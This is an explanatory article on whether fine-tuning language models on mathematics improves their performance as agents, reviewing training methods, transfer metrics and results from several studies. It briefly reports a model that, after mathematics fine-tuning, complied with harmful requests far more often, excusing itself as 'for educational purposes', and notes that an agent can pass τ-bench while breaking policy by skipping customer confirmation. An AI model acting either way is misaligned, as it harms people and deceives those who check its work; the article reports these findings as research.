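# Evaluating fine-tuned language models on agentic tasks outside their post-training, and why results on mathematics may not transfer

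## Post-training, agents and the usual test on mathematics

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning means training such a model further, after its first and largest round of training, to make it behave in a desired way. Researchers who propose a new fine-tuning method often test it on mathematics problems. Many people who use the resulting models instead want an agent, a language model that repeatedly chooses actions and reads the results until it completes a task, such as changing a booking or repairing a program. Whether success on mathematics problems predicts success on agentic tasks is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how developers train models, what an agent's task involves and what a mathematics test measures.

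### Training stages and methods

*On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, divides the training of a language model into three stages. Pre-training on broad text teaches the model language, general reasoning and knowledge of the world. Developers usually don't disclose what that text contains. Mid-training adds selected data, such as code, mathematics or a company's internal documents. Post-training then prepares the model for use by training it to follow instructions, work through problems and hold a conversation.

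These names refer to when a training stage happens rather than how it is done. Thinking Machines took Qwen3-8B-Base, a model from the openly downloadable Qwen family that had not yet gone through post-training, and fine-tuned it on 400,000 mathematics and reasoning prompts with answers from another model. The company called this mid-training because it came before the method it wanted to study. Another laboratory might have called the same step post-training. Finding out what a model was trained on before an experiment therefore requires checking every earlier stage, whatever its label.

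Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example responses. Write x for the prompt, y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the example response and p for the probabilities the model assigns. SFT minimises

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which pushes up the probability of each token in the example, given everything before it. The model gets feedback on every token. But the examples come from somebody else, and as Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out, a model in use has to continue from its own earlier output. If it makes a mistake that no example contains, SFT has given it no guidance on how to go on.

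Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. In the version common for mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one and returns a reward R of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the expected reward, E[R(x, y)], where the model itself now generates y. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against its siblings. The model makes G attempts at the same problem, and attempt i receives the group-relative advantage

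Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in attempts with a negative advantage. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probabilities, and it usually adds a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the reward provides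 no signal.

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own outputs, as RL does, but a teacher model scores every token. With q for the teacher's probabilities, the student minimises

E[ Σₜ ( log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

over responses that the student generates. The quantity is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it reaches zero when student and teacher agree. Thinking Machines illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as plain arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that opened a wrong line of thought. The wrong final answer drew no penalty, since it followed predictably from what stood before it. Nothing in this objective checks whether an answer is correct. The student learns what the teacher would have found likely.

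### What an agent is, formally

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's task with six components. They are easiest to follow in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household.

- The instruction u sets the goal, for example to put a bowl on the coffee table.
- The state s is the situation at a given moment.
- An action a is something the model does, such as "open fridge".
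- An observation o is the text that comes back, such as a list of what the fridge contains, or "Nothing happens".
- The transition function T determines how each action changes the state.
- The reward function R gives a score, usually at the end, often just 1 for success and 0 for failure.

At step t, the model samples an action aₜ from p(· | u, sₜ) and the environment returns oₜ. This repeats until the task ends or the agent runs out of turns. The complete record, τ = (u, a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …), is called a trajectory.

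Xi and colleagues define the state as the actions and observations so far. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) split it into the history of the interaction and the underlying state of the world, such as the contents of a database. The split is useful because an agent sees the world only through its observations and often has to act just to find out what state the world is in.

The training methods carry over to agents with small changes. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, note that many agent environments give only a success or failure signal at the end of an episode, so GRPO applies with little change. A group of trajectories replaces the group of answers, and every action in a trajectory shares that trajectory's advantage. Agent trajectories also contain text that the model did not write. Song and Zheng explain that in distillation for tool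 use and retrieval, observations usually stay in the context but only the model's own tokens count towards the loss.

### One mathematics problem, one customer-service request

*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two models solving a problem about an urn with marbles of two colours, in which two probabilities for a draw without replacement must be equal. One model wrote a program that tried one total after another until the probabilities were equal. The other used algebra. It cancelled the binomial coefficients, found that there must be 3k + 2 marbles of one colour and 5k + 4 of the other, and applied the lower bounds in the problem. Both models correctly answered 190.

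Each mathematics problem contained all the information the models needed. They didn't have to ask anyone questions, and the only outside feedback they could get was the output of their own code. A mistake along the way used extra tokens, but a model that noticed it could go back and start again. A program checked the final answer by comparing it with the correct integer.

τ²-bench puts the agent behind a customer-service desk. Its retail part, which it takes over from the earlier τ-bench, has 115 tasks and a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a policy document and 13 tools, seven of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. In one task the customer, Ivan Hernandez, begins by asking when his order will arrive. According to the script, if the order has not shipped he wants to cancel the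 air purifier in it. If that is impossible he wants to cancel everything, but only for a refund to a gift card, and otherwise he wants to cancel nothing.

The agent has to draw this out piece by piece. The retail policy requires it to verify the customer's identity by email address, or by name and postcode, even if he gives a user ID. Hernandez does not remember his email address, so the agent must ask for his name and postcode. It then looks up the order's status. If the order is still pending, the policy does not let the agent remove a single item, and Hernandez will ask about cancelling the whole order only after the agent explains this. A refund goes back to the original payment method, so whether his condition about the gift card is met depends on a payment record in the database. Before making any change to the database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes.

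Waiting for the user's answer is itself a skill. Kong and colleagues show an agent that asked a customer for a user ID and, in the same turn, called the lookup tool with an example ID copied from the tool's description, and the lookup failed. A model can't make that mistake on the urn problem.

An agent also cannot undo some errors, even if it reasons correctly in the next turn. Under the policy, it can generally act only on pending or delivered orders, so it cannot restore an order it cancelled by mistake. It can change the items in a pending order only once, and after that it cannot modify or cancel the order.

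Checking the result is also more complicated. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward of 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated goal and the agent told the customer everything the task requires, and 0 otherwise. The conversation may take any course. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass this check despite breaking the policy, for instance by making a return without asking for confirmation. τ²-bench added telecom tasks in which the customer has tools as well. In one, the customer reports "No Service", and the agent must talk him through switching off airplane mode and reseating the SIM card. The task counts as solved if the simulated phone ends up connected.

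### The usual experiment

*An RL View of OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of how researchers test a new method. It proposes a variant of on-policy distillation that reuses earlier student outputs. The students are Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each paired with a larger Qwen3 teacher. They train on DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of mathematics problems. The paper reports its main results on six mathematics benchmarks and leaves out-of-domain evaluation to an appendix. Two of the six, MATH-500 and AIME, recur throughout this literature. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the larger MATH benchmark. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school competition whose answers are all integers. Researchers treat each year's examination as a separate test.

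Other studies differ mainly in the details. *R^3* (2026) reports results for Qwen-based models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and three more mathematics benchmarks. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) starts from Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialised for mathematics, at the same two sizes. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) uses Qwen2.5 models and cites their strong mathematical reasoning as the reason. That choice is sensible for testing whether RL can sharpen an ability, but it means that the starting model was not neutral.

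Researchers have good reasons for working this way, and the first is cost. A rule can score an answer without a separate reward model, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) observes that mathematics is attractive because its solutions are unambiguous. Small models also keep training affordable. For τ²-bench, by comparison, Barres and colleagues put the cost of a single pass through all the tasks at about $40, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. That is cheap for one evaluation, but RL needs many attempts at each task.

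Ambiguity is a bigger problem than cost. In 12% of the retail conversations that Barres and colleagues reviewed by hand, the simulated customer made an error that prevented success. The tasks have also needed repair, and the release that *MAD-OPD* (2026) used contained more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. Such problems are rare when the task is a competition question with an integer answer.

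Because many papers report the same benchmarks, their results are also comparable, at least when the starting model and sampling settings match. Small tests limit how much a comparison can show. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues average over 16 attempts per question, and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) averages over 32. Averaging reduces random variation from sampling but does not add questions.

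### From mathematics to other environments

Experiments on agents draw on a wider range of environments, each with its own tools, observations, rules and success check. Nine of them matter most here:

- ALFWorld: household tasks in text, such as finding an object and putting it in the right place.
- WebShop: a simulated online shop in which the agent searches for and buys a product that fits a request.
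- ScienceWorld: a simulated laboratory, also in text, with experiments that take several stages.
- Sokoban: a grid puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
- BabyAI: a simple grid world in which the agent moves about and carries out short instructions.
- τ²-bench: customer service in retail, airline and telecom settings, with a simulated customer and a written policy.
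- Toolathlon: long tasks that require tools from several real software applications.
- SWE-Bench Pro: changes to substantial software projects, which automated tests then check.
- Terminal-Bench 2: varied computing tasks that the agent carries out through a command line.

Suppose a new method raises a small Qwen model's score on AIME. Does the gain transfer to other tasks, such as handling Hernandez's order or fixing a broken program? Was the test new to the model, or had an earlier training stage already included its problems, tools or subject matter? Did the method cause the gain, or would another method have produced the same improvement from the same starting model and data?

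## What it means for a gain to transfer, and how transfer is measured

Researchers use the word "transfer" for at least three claims. Suppose a team trains a small Qwen model on mathematics and then tests it on the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench. The team may claim acquisition, meaning that the model solves more of these tasks than before. It may claim only retention, meaning that the model still solves about as many. Or it may compare two training methods and claim that their ranking is the same in both domains, so the method with the better mathematics score also has the better τ²-bench score.

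Let S(M, b) be the score of model M on a benchmark b outside mathematics. Let M₀ be the starting model, and let M₁ and M₂ be the models that two methods produce from it.

- Acquisition: S(M₁, b) is higher than S(M₀, b).
- Retention: S(M₁, b) is no lower than S(M₀, b), within a stated tolerance.
- Ranking: if M₁ beats M₂ on mathematics, S(M₁, b) is higher than S(M₂, b).

A ranking of two training methods can carry over from mathematics to a new task even if neither method improves the model on that task. Both might make the model worse at customer service, but the method that did better on mathematics might do less harm. The claim that a ranking carries over is also ambiguous, because a team could test it after training with each method on mathematics or after training with each on agent data.

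In a single training run, a model can acquire skill at one task and fail to retain its earlier behavior on another. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 37.5% to 55.1%. But the model also became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. It justified answering, with phrases such as "for educational purposes", in 67.3% of its responses to such requests, up from 6.3%.

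An unchanged score can hide losses too. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers to each question before and after training. If F is the share of questions that went from right to wrong and B the share that went from wrong to right, the score changes by B − F. A model that loses 15% of the questions and gains another 15% therefore keeps the same score. Harmon and colleagues object to this kind of averaging because knowing one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. Similarly, an agent that learns to handle exchanges doesn't thereby make up for forgetting how to handle cancellations.

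### Absolute change and the Transferability Index

The simplest measure is the absolute held-out change, S(M₁, b) − S(M₀, b), in percentage points. Averaging it over several benchmarks requires choosing weights. A plain average gives the 30 questions of an AIME paper the same total weight as the 500 of MATH-500. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each benchmark by its number of problems times the number of runs, so the large benchmarks dominate.

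Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, wanted to know how much a model gains elsewhere for each unit of gain in mathematics. For a group g of benchmarks they first compute the mean relative gain

G(g) = mean over b in g of ( S(M₁, b) − S(M₀, b) ) / S(M₀, b)

and then the Transferability Index

TI = 100 × G(target group) / G(mathematics)

An index of 50 means that the average relative gain in the target group was half that in mathematics. Any index above zero counts as positive transfer.

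Dividing by the starting score lets benchmarks with low starting scores dominate the mean, because a rise from 10% to 20% is a relative gain of 100%, while a rise from 50% to 60% is one of 20%. The relative gain is also undefined if the starting score is zero, as it was for two of the paper's models on AIME. Dividing by the gain in mathematics makes the index large when that gain is small.

### The audit of existing models

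Huan and colleagues tested over 20 openly downloadable reasoning models on twelve benchmarks, four each for mathematics, other reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. They concluded that the training method predicts transfer better than model size or family does.

On non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models in the comparison have a negative index, from −3.1 down to −166.3, while five of the six RL models have a positive one. The exception is DAPO-Qwen-32B, at −6.8. On other reasoning tasks the two groups overlap, although the paper describes RL models as consistently higher. For example, the SFT-trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has an index of 33.4, higher than the RL-trained SimpleRL-7B at 10.0.

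The starting points also differ. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to follow requests, while all six RL models began as base models. An instruction-tuned model's score can fall further because it starts higher. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, Qwen2.5-7B scores 47.4% as a base model and 80.0% after instruction tuning. So the audit can't show how much of the SFT models' decline came from SFT and how much from their starting points.

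### The controlled study

Huan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-14B-Base in different ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and they kept only those with correct final answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions written in Qwen3-32B's "think" mode, with long exploratory reasoning, and another on solutions from its "no-think" mode. For RL, they used GRPO with 16 attempts per problem and a reward for the correct answer. With each method, they trained for about one and a half passes through the problems.

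| Benchmark | Base | SFT (think) | SFT (no-think) | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
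| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on the base model on all twelve benchmarks and beat both SFT models on every one except ACPBench. The SFT models lost ground on all four non-reasoning tasks. (The paper prints 60.0 as the RL model's average on the four other reasoning benchmarks. The scores in the table average 51.0.)

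To explain the difference, the researchers measured how far each model had moved from its starting point. They recorded the activations in every layer, reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, and measured internal drift as the distance between the average positions before and after training. The drift on mathematics was 8.5 for the RL model, 19.2 for the think SFT model and 21.4 for the no-think SFT model. On other reasoning tasks, it was 3.5, 6.7 and 10.9, respectively.

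The researchers also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the probabilities that the base model and each trained model gave to the same tokens. The RL model's divergence from the base model was 0.084 on MATH-500 and 0.019 on IFEval, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 for the no-think SFT model. They had switched off GRPO's usual penalty for diverging from a reference model, so the penalty cannot explain why the RL model stayed close to the base model.

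In one example of the SFT model's shift, both models were asked to repeat a request and then write a resignation email. The RL model did so, but the SFT model deliberated about what the instructions meant and then got stuck repeating itself for 3,120 tokens.

Internal drift does not track the SFT models' lost scores, which weakens it as an explanation for them. On non-reasoning tasks, drift was nearly the same for the RL model (36.9) and the think SFT model (38.2), yet the RL model's average score rose by 7.6 points while the think SFT model's fell by 24.5. The no-think SFT model drifted about three times as far (113.7) but lost fewer points (16.6) than the think SFT model.

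The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* changes the paper's earlier explanation of transfer. It now attributes transfer to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own outputs, whether the signal comes from RL or from supervised learning. On this account, on-policy distillation belongs with RL.

### Working the index by hand

The no-think SFT model's relative gains on the four mathematics benchmarks are 23%, 40%, 28% and −19%, which average 18%. Its gains on the other reasoning benchmarks are 14% on GPQA-Diamond, −21% on LiveCodeBench, 548% on ACPBench and −7% on HeadQA, which average 134%. Dividing the second average by the first and multiplying by 100 gives the index of 741.5 that the paper reports. This is the highest index of the models compared, although this model gained the least on mathematics.

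The 548% comes from ACPBench's rise from 10.7 to 69.3. Removing that one benchmark changes every result:

| | SFT (think) | SFT (no-think) | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative gain, mathematics | 157% | 18% | 176% |
| Mean relative gain, other reasoning | 135% | 134% | 148% |
| Transferability Index | 86 | 741.5 | 84 |
| Index without ACPBench | −0.5 | −25 | 15 |
| Mean change without ACPBench, in points | +0.9 | −0.9 | +9.5 |

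The paper reports transfer indices of 68.6 for the think SFT model and 79.6 for the RL model, but calculating them from its own scores gives 86 and 84. With ACPBench included, RL ranks last of the three models. Without it, RL ranks first and the other two show no positive transfer. So RL still ranks above SFT on these tasks when ACPBench is excluded, because of gains in science and programming that are easy to see in the raw scores. The reported sizes are not supported, though, since an index of 15 indicates much weaker transfer than one of 80.

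Two models from the audit made similar gains on the four other reasoning benchmarks but have very different indices. DAPO-Qwen-32B gained an average of 21.6 points and has an index of 15.8, while the RL version of General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B gained 21.9 points and has an index of 262.9. DAPO-Qwen-32B's index is low mainly because its mathematics scores rose so much from a low start. The point gain is therefore the first thing to check when judging whether a model got better at something, and the index is a secondary description.

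### ACPBench asks about planning

Huan and colleagues say their tests include agent planning, by which they mean *ACPBench*, a set of questions. To build it, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) took existing formal descriptions of twelve domains, added a thirteenth of their own, and wrote templates to put them all into plain English. They used planning software to work out the correct answers and turned the results into yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice ones.

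In one example, eight people each hold an item, and the model must pick the only possible trade, the one where both people hold what the option says they hold. In other questions, the model must determine what an action would change, whether a sequence of actions reaches the goal, or whether a step in a plan is unnecessary.

ALFWorld, the text household, is one of the 13 domains in ACPBench. An agent in ALFWorld has to open the fridge to find out what is in it, whereas an ACPBench question describes the whole situation and the model only has to choose one of four options. Kokel and colleagues chose this design because an agent that reaches a goal may have done so without planning, and because a problem can have many valid plans. A high score therefore shows knowledge about plans. None of the twelve benchmarks required a model to act in an environment, so the study does not show whether mathematics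 training makes a model a better agent.

Kokel and colleagues ran a small test of whether a model that gets better at answering ACPBench questions also gets better at writing plans. They fine-tuned Granite-code, an 8-billion-parameter model, on questions from eight domains, and its multiple-choice accuracy in those domains rose from about 20% to over 90%. When it wrote plans for problems from another benchmark, its score rose from 24 to 44 on Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, and from 14 to 15 on Logistics, where the task is to deliver packages. Both domains had been in the training data. The gain in question-answering carried over partly to planning in Blocksworld and hardly at all in Logistics, and writing a plan is still easier than carrying one out while the environment responds.

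### When training runs for longer

Whether SFT on mathematics damages other abilities depends on when training stops. Ren and colleagues first repeated the experiment in outline, training Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through their mathematics data. Mathematics scores rose a lot, science and programming scores rose a little, and IFEval scores fell, much as Huan and colleagues had found. When they continued to eight passes, scores outside mathematics typically dipped and then recovered. The final model scored 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond and 68.9% on IFEval, compared with 44.1% and 64.2% for the base model.

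Repetition seems to matter more than the number of updates. After 640 updates, a model trained on eight passes through 2,500 examples scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one trained on a single pass through 20,000 examples scored 46.8%. Data quality and model size also matter. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing from the data that had helped the 14-billion-parameter model.

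Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same base model, with the same problems and number of updates. This time SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and results on the other tasks were mixed. They do not claim that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the reward setup. Harmon and colleagues, who compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after training, found the effects of SFT and RL on forgetting similar enough to report together. The advantage of RL in Huan and colleagues' study therefore looks like a real result about one short training schedule but a weak basis for a general rule.

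### Which subjects gain from mathematics

*Breaking Barriers* examines only RL with answers that a program can check, and whether its gains extend to other domains. Hu and colleagues first compared 18 RL-trained models with the models they started from, on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains their RL training had covered and lost 3.19 points in other domains. Eight of the 18 models scored lower even in their own training domains, while one gained 30 points.

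On average, models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on programming, but lost 0.27 on knowledge-heavy tasks.

Because those 18 models differed in data, algorithm and much else, Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Each copy got 40,000 problems from a single domain and the same GRPO settings. Besides the change in points, they report an odds ratio. With a for accuracy after training, c for accuracy before, and n for a benchmark's problems times runs, it is

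Σ n·a·(1 − c) / Σ n·c·(1 − a)

A value above 1 means improvement. The copy trained on mathematics had a value of 1.19 on mathematics (+3.13 points) and 0.93 on everything else (−1.81 points), and both differences were statistically significant. The result for everything else combines a gain in programming with a loss on knowledge-heavy tasks. Training on programming helped mathematics less reliably. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy problems improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-heavy problems.

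Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps in a formal language, whereas legal and medical questions require interpretation and outside knowledge. The explanation fits the data, but results in knowledge-heavy subjects depend partly on the model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points, a small but significant gain. The much larger RL model in Huan and colleagues' study gained 2.6 points on healthcare exams.

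None of the 16 benchmarks tests an agent, and an agentic task doesn't fall neatly on either side of the division. Hernandez's request combines strict rules about orders with a policy and a customer's wishes that the agent has to interpret. (How agents trained in one environment do in another is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

### What a low starting score can hide

ACPBench's multiple-choice questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7%, which is too far below that for lack of knowledge alone to explain. A more likely cause is that the scoring program couldn't parse many of the answers, for example because the model kept writing after answering or never named an option.

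The scores after training support the same conclusion. The three trained models all scored between 65.4% and 69.3%, although the no-think model had barely improved at mathematics and the other two had improved greatly. If better reasoning from mathematics had caused the rise, the no-think model should have gained much less than the others, but it gained the most. Learning to finish with a clear answer, which all three kinds of training teach, would explain why the models rose to similar scores.

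Kokel and colleagues' experiments show how much a score can depend on the form of the prompt. Without fine-tuning, Granite-code scored 17% on multiple-choice questions from five domains when the prompt contained only the question, and 31% when it also contained two examples with answers. Models that had not been fine-tuned did best when the examples gave only the answers, so step-by-step reasoning does not explain the improvement.

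*Breaking Barriers* reports similar scores. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions whose answers are yes, no or maybe, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 3.26%, and Fino1-8B, a finance model trained from it, scored 1.28%. Random guessing would get about a third of such questions right, so both scores are poor measures of medical ability. Hu and colleagues nevertheless count the drop as evidence that training on finance does not help with medicine.

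Format failures can also look like forgetting. In Huan and colleagues' study, the think SFT model's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks for a judgement between two options. Ren and colleagues gave the same base model similar training, and its HaluEval score rose from 54.7% to 72.8%. Their longer training schedule doesn't explain the difference, since one of their single-pass runs reached 75.2%. The difference more likely comes from how the two teams prompted the models and read their answers.

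Even the mathematics scores depend on such choices. Ren and colleagues measured 77.8% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-14B-Base, while Huan and colleagues measured 60.4%. If the higher figure were the baseline, the no-think model's 77.2% would not be a gain, and the RL model's gain would shrink from 27.4 points to 10. This comparison is rough because a different test set-up might also have raised the trained models' scores.

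Harmon and colleagues offer a partial correction. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, the share it really knows is then

(k·a − 1) / (k − 1)

or zero if that is negative. For Qwen3-14B-Base on ACPBench the result is zero, and for the no-think model it is 59%. The formula removes lucky guesses, but it treats an unreadable answer as a wrong one, and Harmon and colleagues warn that an apparent loss or gain may only reflect how easily a prompt draws out what the model knows. In their own tests they gave base models a few examples to teach the answer format. A cruder check is to replace ACPBench's 10.7 with the 25 that guessing would earn. The RL model's index then falls from 84 to 34, and the no-think model's from 741.5 to 227.

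This problem is harder to detect in agentic tasks than in multiple-choice tests, where a score below the guessing rate can reveal a formatting failure. A base model that cannot write a valid tool call will score close to zero in every environment that requires one. Training that happens to fix the calls will then raise its scores in all of these environments, and the rise will look like transfer of reasoning unless researchers count invalid calls before and after training, or compare the model with one trained only on the format.

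## Why a model that improves at mathematics may not act better

A mathematics benchmark tests whether a model can derive an answer from a problem that contains all the information it needs. An agent also has to derive answers, but first it must find out what its situation is, and it may have to wait for someone else before continuing. It has to notice when an action has failed, keep track of what it has changed, and recognise when the task is finished. Mathematics training gives a model little practice at any of this and may disrupt useful habits it had already learned. If so, a higher mathematics score alone is weak evidence that the model will be a better agent.

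This argument concerns whether better mathematics results are evidence of a better agent. Mathematics training could still sometimes produce better agents, and the argument would fail if better reasoning generally improved the other skills too. Experiments can test whether a model can solve a problem yet fail to act on the solution, whether mathematics training leaves the skills needed for acting unchanged, and whether it can make them worse.

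### The same problem in text and on a web page

One way to separate reasoning from acting is to keep the problem and change only how the model has to answer it. Amazon's *Portable Reasoning* does this by putting questions from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, into web pages. The model had to read the question, click on an input box, type the answer and submit it. Compared with the same questions in plain text, it did substantially worse on MATH, and its accuracy on GSM8K collapsed. Its reasoning also changed to statements that there was an input field and that it would type the answer, with hardly any algebra in between.

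Trouble reading the page could also explain the drop, so the researchers ran a version with the question's text in the prompt. The article gives no figures for this or any of its other comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from trouble reading.

Amazon's researchers then ran RL inside the page on a few thousand MATH questions, rewarding the model only for submitting the correct answer. After about one pass through the questions, the gap had shrunk drastically. Scores also rose on page-based questions from MMLU, a broad exam in subjects such as history, law and medicine. The researchers conclude that the model became better at reasoning in interactive settings. But the MMLU pages also had a question to read and an answer to submit, so an equally good explanation is that the model may have learned only to use the page, which let it show what it already knew. On either explanation,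 the gap shrank because the model practised acting, with mathematics as the content.

### Mathematics training in text alone

Kong and colleagues come closest to testing the question directly. They used on-policy distillation to train four copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one each on mathematics problems in text, mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, ALFWorld, and customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. They tested every copy in all four settings. The mathematics test combines AIME 2026 with 100 questions from BeyondAIME, a harder set, and each copy took it both with and without the interpreter.

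| Training | Mathematics, interpreter offered | Mathematics, no tools | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7 | 42.4 | 12.9 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics in text | 38.0 | 41.3 | 21.4 | 42.5 |
| Mathematics with interpreter | 52.4 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 51.0 |
| ALFWorld | 38.3 | 41.7 | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| τ²-bench | 26.2 | 36.7 | 22.9 | 61.1 |

The starting model could already solve many of these mathematics problems in text, scoring 42.4% without an interpreter, but offering it one cut its accuracy to 16.7%. The text-trained copy scored 38.0% with the interpreter available, because training had recovered most of that loss by steering the model away from the tool. Without the interpreter, the copy scored 41.3%, slightly below the starting model, so its gain with the interpreter available does not appear to reflect better mathematics.

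In the transcripts, the model shifted from using the tool to answering without it. It tried the tool in 14.4% of attempts, down from 70.4%. Correct answers reached without the tool rose from 2.4% of all attempts to 30.1%, while correct answers that involved it fell from 14.3% to 7.9%. The model also wrote fewer brute-force search programs, with loop-like code appearing in 97 attempts, down from 304. Much of the shift seems to depend on how a response begins. When Kong and colleagues limited the teacher's feedback to the first 1,000 token positions, tool attempts still fell from 71.0% to 21.6%.

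Training in ALFWorld had almost the same effect on the mathematics test as text-only training. It raised the score with the interpreter to 38.3% and cut tool attempts to 11.5%. Finding objects in a simulated kitchen is unlikely to have taught competition mathematics, so the rise after text-only training is poor evidence that the model gained mathematical skill.

On the agentic tests, the text-trained copy's score rose from 12.9% to 21.4% in ALFWorld and from 41.5% to 42.5% on τ²-bench. The τ²-bench change is eight more successes in 800 attempts, too few to count as an improvement. The ALFWorld gain is larger, but the copy trained on customer service gained about as much there, so the cause may be something that several kinds of distillation provide, such as more persistence, rather than mathematics.

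Text-only mathematics training therefore did not visibly lower either agentic score, and it barely improved the customer service score. The experiment cannot show how a real improvement in mathematics would have affected these scores, because the training did not produce one. In a separate run, the teacher had itself been trained with RL on text-only mathematics, and its student reached 46.0% without tools, but Kong and colleagues tested that student only on mathematics.

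### Mathematics with an interpreter

The copy that learned mathematics with a Python interpreter improved in every column of the table. Its score without tools rose by only 2 points, while its ALFWorld score rose by 27 and its τ²-bench score by 9.5, so better derivation can hardly explain much of the gains on those two benchmarks. Unlike the text-trained copy, this copy had practised writing a program, reading the output and deciding what to do next.

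In ALFWorld, the trained copy kept going for longer than the starting model, taking about 19 actions per task instead of 13. The share of actions that repeated the previous one fell from 4.5% to 0.7%. In one task, the goal was to put a bowl on the coffee table. The starting model gave up after searching some empty drawers, while the trained copy went on to the dining tables and found the bowl. It tried to put the bowl down without walking to the coffee table, got the response "Nothing happens", then walked over and finished the task.

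On τ²-bench, 55 of the 76 additional successes came from retail tasks. The trained copy made all the look-ups a retail task required in 67.5% of conversations, compared with 54.5% for the starting model. When one customer wanted to change a payment method, the starting model assumed that the order already used the requested card. The trained copy looked up the order, found a different card, checked the customer's gift card balance, asked for confirmation and made the change. In telecom, the score barely rose, from 39.4% to 40.9%.

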